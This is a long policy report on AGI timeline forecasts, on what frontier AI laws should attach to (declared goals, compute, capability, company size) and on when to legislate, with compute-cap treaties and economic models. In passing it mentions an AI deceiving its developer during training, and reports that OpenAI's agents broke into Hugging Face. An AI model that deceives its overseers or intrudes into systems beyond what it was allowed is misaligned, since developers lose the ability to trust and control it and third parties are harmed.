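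Someone who raises their expectations of AI after the recent misses could overcorrect. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined an earlier Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on other measures. Todd and most others also correctly forecast that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, so a forecaster can underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right about its economic effects.

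### Predictions that came due long ago

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest people but too far off for many of them to remember to check.

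These failures are weaker evidence against today's short timelines than they seem. Until AGI arrives, every prediction of it that comes due will have been too early, while predictions that are too late can't yet be proven wrong. The recent record includes predictions that were too late only because it covers intermediate steps, such as the mathematics problem that researchers had expected AI to solve in about 2054.

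An older forecast shows how an AI timeline can fail even when its projection of computing power holds. *Katja Grace*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on when he expected computing power to match the human brain. Computers reached his projected level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

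In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used a similar method. She worked out how fast the computing available for training was growing and combined five guesses about the amount AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but considers her median, in the 2050s, about 20 years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the calculation, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

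Moravec was too early and Cotra apparently too late, although both were roughly right about the growth of computing. It is harder to decide how much computing amounts to AGI, and current forecasts have a similar problem with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear which time horizon would let AI replace a lab's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

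### What each side has to gain

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company heads have a strong incentive to announce short timelines because they are competing for investment, and compares them to tobacco executives talking about tobacco's safety. The incentive is real, but company heads may also have seen unreleased models, so ignoring their forecasts entirely would waste information.

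Groups that want governments to act have a similar incentive, since a close date makes their case more urgent. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the same post that forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. But the AI Futures Project has published results that weaken its case. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034 at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* disclosed an error in a graph published with the original scenario. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, though at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central model.

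Critics have reputations to defend too. Gary Marcus has spent years arguing that companies oversell AI, and he would lose standing if short timelines proved right. He called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". According to Todd, Marcus also dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about AI's progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the few people who predicted that progress correctly.

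In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford points out that forecasters gain attention and reputation even when they are often wrong. He gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose method worked poorly but who heavily advertised his successes. An adviser should therefore look for a full list of someone's forecasts, not a selection.

A forecaster's incentives affect how much a prediction should change one's mind. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of AGI within three years at 20%. A lab leader who is raising money might predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his prediction should raise the adviser's estimate only to 27%. A well-known sceptic might make the same prediction 30% of the time if it were coming and 5% if it weren't, so hers should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. These numbers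 are invented, but the same reasoning applies to predictions that AGI will come later, so a safety group that lengthens its timelines also deserves extra attention.

### What prominent individuals expect

In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Christiano is a safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable because they concern different capabilities, but Christiano says his most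 obvious error has been expecting much slower progress.

In his lectures, Christiano (2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) says that no quantitative model or comparable class of past events can give a probability of AI taking over, so any number is someone's opinion.

Amodei's milestone is a "country of geniuses in a data center". In February 2026 he gave it a 90% chance within ten years and thought it might come within a few, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026). The 90% figure alone does little to narrow down his median, which could be two years away or seven. His record on dates is mixed. He had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic but accepts that it was not yet true everywhere, and Zvi judges the prediction clearly wrong.

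Google DeepMind's leaders have used a lower bar, AI that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can do. Its co-founder Shane Legg wrote on his blog in 2011 that he expected AGI in 2028, and in 2023 he still gave even odds of AGI by then. Demis Hassabis told CNBC in March 2025 that it would take five to ten years. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026). That milestone is very close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but Patel attaches no probability to this prediction, so it is hard to tell how confident he is.

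The best-known sceptics mostly argue about methods instead of dates. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however large they become. If he is right, extending present trends can't tell us when AGI will arrive. Gary Marcus did commit to a date in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included following the plot of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The bet is useful because its terms define what would prove Marcus wrong, although a system could fail the cooking task and still automate AI research.

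### Mixing a fast and a slow forecast

An adviser who can't decide between two camps can give each a weight. Let F be the chance of a milestone by some date on the fast view, S the chance on the slow view, and w the weight on the fast view. Then:

combined chance = w × F + (1 − w) × S

This example uses TED-AI as the milestone. The fast view gives it a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the midpoint of the 35–65% range from Lifland and colleagues. The fast view's figures for 2030 and 2040 are assumptions. The slow view uses the roughly 20% chance by 2039 implied by the answers of LEAP's experts, and assumes small chances for the earlier dates. Treating the two forecasts as being about one milestone is an approximation, because LEAP's AGI doesn't match TED-AI exactly. The weights are illustrative.

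| By the end of | Fast view | Slow view | 20% fast, 80% slow | 50% fast, 50% slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 1% | 11% | 26% |
| 2030 | 85% | 5% | 21% | 45% |
| 2040 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 58% |

The median falls around 2034 with equal weights and after 2040 with 20/80 weights. Averaging the two camps' medians instead would give a date around 2042 and hide the substantial chance of TED-AI by 2027 under either set of weights.

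Except for 2027, these results depend most on the choice of weights. Each extra ten points of weight on the fast view adds about five points to the chance by 2027 and eight points to the chance by 2030. Doubling the slow view's figure for 2040 from 20% to 40% raises the 20/80 result from 35% to 51%, a smaller increase than the 23 points from switching to equal weights. For 2027, moving from the bottom to the top of the AI Futures Project's range raises the equal-weight result from 18% to 33%, which matters as much as the choice between the two sets of weights.

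Other people's forecasts suggest what weights they might accept. Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year would correspond to a weight of about two-thirds on the fast view, and more if superintelligence is harder to reach than TED-AI. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His first two figures almost match the equal mixture, though his milestone is easier. He allows for recursive self-improvement either speeding up progress or stalling for lack of computing power, and reserves some probability for being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

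The recent run of underestimates supports a weight above 20%, as does Christiano's view that there is no evidence of technical progress slowing within the next four years, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The fast view relies heavily on one company's data, much of it redacted, which is a reason not to go far above 50%. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and writes in thezvi that he worries some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

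The weights should also change with events. If 2027 ends without TED-AI, someone who began with equal weights should cut the fast view's share to about 34%, because TED-AI had a 50% chance of arriving that year under the fast view and only 1% under the slow view. Someone who began with 20% on the fast view should cut it to 11%. These figures assume that nobody has deliberately slowed development. After a long pause, the absence of TED-AI would be much weaker evidence against the fast view.

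So far, the fast view assumes no such slowdown. Suppose there is a 30% chance of one, and that it would halve the fast view's probabilities for 2027 and 2030 and lower its 2040 probability by a tenth. The slow view needs no discount, because LEAP did not ask its panelists to assume that development continues unhindered. The 20/80 mixture then falls to 9% by 2027, 18% by 2030 and 34% by 2040, and the equal mixture to 22%, 39% and 56%. The largest change is about six points, much smaller than the effect of the weights. A legislator deciding whether to impose a slowdown still needs the undiscounted figures.

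### What makes a timeline credible

A credible timeline includes a milestone that outsiders could recognise and probabilities for different dates. Harford traces this standard to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. Tetlock found that many experts were too vague for anyone to hold them to account, so he asked them for an objective measure and a deadline. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, notes that the term "AGI" is becoming less useful as an objective measure.

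The forecaster should also state the conditions and explain the method. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves" and that a policymaker who relies on one must be able to justify it to the public. They are writing about estimates of human extinction, not forecasting in general (Narayanan advises the LEAP project), but their demand applies to AGI dates as well. The AI Futures Project meets it better than most, since readers can inspect its assumptions and reject the ones they find weak.

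A forecaster's track record is useful if someone has scored all of their forecasts, including the dull ones. AI systems could soon provide long records at low cost. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Legislators mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as when TED-AI would arrive with and without a given law.

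Finally, a credible forecaster changes the estimate when evidence arrives and explains why. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a lab's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave four reasons, including newly tested models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. Months earlier, the group had moved its dates later. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that each was too small. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have, as a group, moved their main date earlier in every round since 2016.

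## Deciding what a rule should attach to

An adviser who has estimated the chance of AGI by 2030 still has to say whom a law should cover. Every rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings a company or product under it. For example, taking deposits brings a company under banking law. Legislators who want to prevent a harm can't wait for it to happen, so they pick a stand-in, something that tends to come before it. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a stand-in that doesn't work.

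A rule on frontier AI could attach to any of five things:

| Trigger | When it takes effect | Easiest way around it | What an inspector checks | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared goal | Before the company spends anything | Reword the goal | Public statements | Covers tiny academic projects, misses silent labs |
| Developer's size | Before a training run | Split spending among subsidiaries | Accounts | Misses cheap but dangerous models |
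| Training compute | When a run starts | Move computing to stages the rule doesn't count | Chip and power records | Covers ordinary models as computing gets cheaper |
| Measured capability | Once a system has the ability | Avoid testing for it | Test results | Misses abilities that nobody tested |
| Use | Once someone uses the system | Keep the system in-house | Users' records | Covers ordinary employers, misses danger during training |

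The trigger determines only who the rule covers. Their obligations can range from publishing a report to getting a licence for each training run.

### The declared goal as a trigger

A declaration can come years before anything else a regulator could measure. When OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, its models could not hold a conversation and it had little to sell, so none of the thresholds in today's laws would have covered it. Declarations are also easy to check, because anyone can read them.

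But a company can escape the rule by changing its wording. Of the three imaginary labs compared earlier, the rule would cover Alder, which has declared AGI as its goal, and miss Cedar, which wants AGI just as much but doesn't say so. Alder could easily stop saying so too. Anthropic already prefers "powerful AI", and another lab could describe the same project as an automated researcher or a better office assistant. Legislators would then lose the early warning that made declarations useful.

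A broader rule could cover attempts to build AGI under any name, but a court would then have to decide what AGI is. GPT-6 Astra comes close to meeting one definition and falls far short of another, so a company could correctly deny that it was pursuing AGI under the definition it preferred. Companies also need to know in advance what a law forbids, which is difficult when the definition is disputed.

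The rule would also wrongly include small academic projects that could never pay for a frontier model, and wrongly leave out Mistral. In the US, penalising a company for what it says would invite a free-speech challenge, although courts accept statements as evidence of intent.

### What intent does in weapons law

Supporters of a goal-based rule can reply that laws often depend on intent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, gives an example in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans the use in combat of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A laser rangefinder that blinds a soldier by accident does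 not violate the protocol.

This test works because a weapon's design shows its purpose, at least partly. An inspector can examine its power and aiming system without asking the manufacturer about its intent. A training run offers much less evidence of its purpose. The run that produces a better office assistant may also be a step toward AGI, and Alder's chips and code could look just like Birch's, even though Birch only wants to sell software.

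Accidents also matter more with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that the protocol's wording doesn't stop anyone from making such a laser unintentionally, but a treaty on superintelligence has to prevent unintentional development. A lab that built superintelligence while trying to improve a product would be just as dangerous as one that had set out to build it.

They solve this by inferring the aim from what a developer does. Article I of the draft forbids countries to develop superintelligence or "seek to develop" it. Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits has that aim. Inspectors would not have to prove what a lab wanted, and the presumption would cover Alder, Birch and Cedar alike. In practice, the treaty would rely mostly on the limits. The ban on seeking superintelligence would matter mainly for a project that tried to reach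 it by a new method that needed little computing.

### Three proposals for a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) has the widest support of any proposed ban. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October and soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. An accompanying note cites the "stated goal" of many leading companies as a reason for concern, but the ban would apply to any developer, whatever its stated goal.

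The statement does not specify a technical limit, an inspector, or who would decide whether scientists agree. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, reads it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (The Daily Beast, *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*). The signatures therefore show support for a principle, but legislators would still have to write the rule.

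Anthony Aguirre had already proposed specific limits in *Keep the Future Human*, measured in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure AI computing. He would forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 operations in total, including training and data preparation, and any system that runs at more than 10^20 operations per second. Developers would have to report models that took more than 10^25 operations.

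Chips would help enforce these caps. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages, and an inspector could time its replies. A chip that answers within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Manufacturers could also restrict which other chips a chip connects to, or make it stop working unless a regulator renews its licence.

Aguirre expects the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but concedes that they would probably not prevent an AGI able to do great damage, so for AGI he relies on liability. Anyone who builds or operates a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm it did, even if not at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they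 can guarantee its safety. Birch would therefore face the same liability as Alder for the same product.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 operations. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous.

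A coalition led by the US and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and send inspectors to data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running nonstop at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take four years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. The chip limit would therefore make it impractical to break the ban secretly on one small cluster, but someone could still use one to avoid monitoring.

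Better methods would gradually make any fixed cap on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. They would therefore also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, that it could enable some authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

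The two sets of limits follow from different views of the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is likely if training continues has reason to accept the treaty's drawbacks, while someone who thinks a dangerous system would give plenty of warning has little reason to ban training runs smaller than those of 2025.

### Compute, capability and use

Training compute is a convenient trigger for ordinary regulation too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the chips and electricity and roughly predict a new model's capabilities. California's legislature relied on this in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

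That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer before it responds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute alone therefore predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to.

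Even the count of operations is open to dispute. Suppose a lab uses 6 × 10^25 operations for its final training run, 3 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model, and 2 × 10^25 on a run that failed partway. The total is 11 × 10^25, which exceeds a limit of 10^26, but leaving out either the generated data or the failed run brings it under the limit. Legislators can specify what counts, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to set different rules and companies to plan their training around them.

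A capability trigger avoids this problem because it measures something much closer to the danger. But if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. Scher and colleagues add that stopping is harder after someone has trained a dangerous system than before, since governments then have to control everyone who can run it. Capability tests work better for deciding what a company must do once another trigger has brought it under the law, because the law can then require the company to run the tests.

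Rules on how AI is used work well for decisions about loans or insurance claims, where the harm depends on what a customer does with the system. They work poorly for an AI that deceives its developer during training, before it has any customers. They can also cover far too much. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

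### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the rule to the company, as financial regulation often does. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Some of the worst risks, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging safety checks, do not come from any particular model, and a rule on companies can address these. Large companies also change more slowly than models, so the legislature would have to update the threshold less often.

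The sample law still refers to an aim, since it counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model abilities comparable to or better than human cognition across many kinds of task. This wording leaves out a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software. Cedar would gain nothing by keeping quiet, because a foreseeable aim is enough, and Birch could hardly deny that its general-purpose systems were heading toward such abilities. A law can therefore use an aim to exclude narrow research, provided a court can infer that aim from the work itself.

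Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for whether businesses are under common control. The more serious objection is that a small developer could build something dangerous. If the cost of building AI with a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that costs $1 billion now would cost about $12 million in four years. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to risks from AI behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would need their own rules anyway, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

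### What American laws use

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, bases its duties on both training compute and company revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that it covers developers that have trained or begun training a frontier model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

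New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its triggers close to California's, with the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test. Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, counts three states with laws that require safety frameworks.

Neither California's law nor New York's depends on whether a company wants to build AGI, and no law in force elsewhere appears to. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the EU AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The closest California's law comes to testing a company's aims is in its definitions. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", and a developer can qualify by starting a training run for which it intends to use enough computing power. Both definitions concern technical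 plans that leave records.

California's revenue test could miss a company that a goal-based rule would cover. Safe Superintelligence announced superintelligence as its only product, so it could spend billions of dollars on research while earning almost nothing. It would then escape the heavier duties despite having one of the plainest declared goals in the industry. A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover such a company without considering its goals. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

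A state could still make use of declared goals by requiring every large developer to disclose what it is trying to build, which research it plans to automate, and when either changes. Developers could not then avoid the law by keeping quiet about their goals, because silence would violate it. California already forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so requiring them to describe their aims truthfully would be a modest extension.

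A law with a clear trigger can still be weak. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. If ARI is right that the federal government regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, then federal intervention is strong but its trigger is unclear. Companies can't prepare for a rule whose trigger they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it fairly. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, so the rules would again attach to the company.

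### Bostrom's model of shared ownership

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the racing model described earlier, considers who should own the companies that build AGI. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which one or more ordinary corporations would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. The host government would promise not to seize these corporations, but could still set safety standards or halt development of more advanced models.

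Bostrom thinks this could be in place sooner than a new international organisation, because it relies on existing property law and is close to how AI companies work now. A rival that owned shares would also have somewhat less reason to race. He compares his model with a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts the nationalised project at 0.96 and global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, so share ownership has only a small advantage.

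A company can be widely owned but controlled by a few people. Bostrom's example includes shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. If the founders' shares made up 1% of the total and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely too, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

The model also leaves the choice of trigger to the host government, and it could make a strict rule harder to pass. Bostrom wants powerful people around the world to own shares so that they will defend the company against confiscation. Those shareholders would have the same financial reason to oppose a halt in development.

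## Timing a rule when the arrival date is uncertain

A rule with a good trigger can still come too early to be well informed or too late to help. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, a government could control it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow" because people and businesses have come to depend on the technology.

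The record since then is better than the dilemma suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, regulators have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, and when a few competent organisations ran a dangerous system and could build in layers of precaution, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. They have struggled most with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities.

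Frontier AI is hard to define, but for now only a few companies with very large data centres can build it. That makes it easier to control today than it will be if cheaper methods let many more developers build it. According to the article, regulation often arrives late and then catches up, as it did with millions of polluting cars. Catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

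### What happened to the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act early, in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use, with stricter duties for "high-risk" uses such as law enforcement, managing workers and running critical infrastructure. It contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Legislators added such duties during the negotiations, largely in response to ChatGPT and its rivals.

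| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk duties apply to AI built into products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

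The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that postponed the last two dates from August 2026 and August 2027. Companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish, and that the law will presume a company compliant if it follows the published standards.

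The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission had wanted the new dates to be the latest possible start dates, with the duties applying earlier if the standards were ready. The final law fixed the dates instead, which gives companies more certainty but rules out earlier protection.

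AI changed a great deal between the drafting of the EU AI Act and its enforcement. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI introduced o1, which made such thresholds less reliable. By August 2026, METR had estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold without a new law, which fits Collingridge's advice to keep options open and make technologies easier to control.

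Starting early still helped the EU, which already had a bill under way when general-purpose models took off. Its duties for those models applied less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But there are still no binding duties for the high-risk uses that were the original draft's main subject. A rule's lead time therefore includes the time needed to write standards and hire inspectors, as well as to pass the law.

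### The chance of being too late

The table below gives the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives within a rule's lead time, using the fast and slow views from the earlier comparison of forecasters. It assumes work on the rule starts at the beginning of 2027 and spreads each view's probability evenly between the dates in that comparison.

| Lead time | Fast view | Slow view | 20% fast, 80% slow | 50% fast, 50% slow |
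|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 0.5% | 5% | 13% |
| 18 months | 56% | 1.7% | 13% | 29% |
| 36 months | 73% | 3.7% | 18% | 39% |
| 60 months | 86% | 6.5% | 22% | 46% |

All four lead times are realistic. The EU passed its amendment in eight months, so six months would suit an emergency measure. California took 15 months from the veto of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect. The EU took 63 months to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its duties for general-purpose AI, or 44 months counting from ChatGPT's release.

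The 25% figure is probably too high, because forecasters who expect AI research to accelerate would put more of 2027's probability in the second half. The fast view also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. With equal weights on the two views, cutting the lead time from 60 months to 18 reduces the chance of being late from 46% to 29%. A legislature could reduce that chance further by passing a rule now that applies only once a model reaches a measured capability.

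### When to start

Knowing the chance of being late doesn't settle whether to start now. Let C be the cost of acting early when waiting would have done no harm, and H the harm that a timely rule avoids. Let p be the probability that a rule started now would be in time while one started later would be too late. Acting now wastes C with probability 1 − p, and waiting loses H with probability p. Acting now is therefore better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

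p > C / (C + H)

If an unneeded rule costs $1 billion and a timely one avoids $20 billion of harm, a government should act once the probability that the rule is needed now exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore act even if there is up to a 95% chance that it could safely wait.

It is easy to use the wrong probability here. If TED-AI arrives before even a rule started now could bind, starting now gains nothing. The relevant p covers only arrivals that the earlier start would beat and the later one would miss. These are its values for a one-year wait:

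| Lead time | Fast view | Slow view | 50% fast, 50% slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31% | 1.2% | 16% |
| 18 months | 12% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 36 months | 12% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 60 months | 1% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

With equal weights and a 5% threshold, a government should start at once on any of these rules except the one that takes 60 months. On the fast view, that rule would almost certainly be late whether work began in 2027 or 2028, so it would be better to find a quicker rule. The risk grows if the government keeps postponing. With equal weights, there is about a 6% chance that putting off the 60-month rule for five years would make it miss an arrival it could have beaten.

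Under the slow view alone, p never reaches 5%. Someone confident in that view can reasonably wait a year on a rule with this ratio of costs to benefits. But an adviser who gives the fast view even a 20% chance of being right should start on a six-month rule now, because p is then 7%.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that a timely rule works. If it prevents only a fraction q of the harm, the condition becomes:

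p > C / (C + qH)

If H is twenty times C and the rule prevents only a quarter of the harm, the threshold rises from 5% to 17%. A rule written for the wrong technology prevents little of the harm (a low q), however early it is passed. The EU's AI Act would have had this problem with general-purpose models if legislators had not changed the first draft.

A rule may also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can. If weaker competition tripled the cost of an unneeded rule, the threshold would be 13% for a rule that worked perfectly and 38% for one that prevented a quarter of the harm. An early rule can also make a better one harder to pass later, because companies that have paid to comply with it will want to keep it.

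The opposite danger is that a very large H, such as human extinction, puts almost any p above the threshold, even for a rule that would do very little. The argument should then be about q, since a rule that doesn't reduce the risk isn't worth having, however high p is.

### What economic models add

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no value. The exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, so the result also depends heavily on whether the measures work.

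Jones had earlier asked when a society should stop using a technology that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, it should continue as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the yearly growth that AI brings, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today and assumes growth of 10%. If δ is 1%, the loss is 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

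How long society should keep running AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, society would run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Larger risks can be worth taking if AI also cures diseases, because people then gain years of life and not just more goods.

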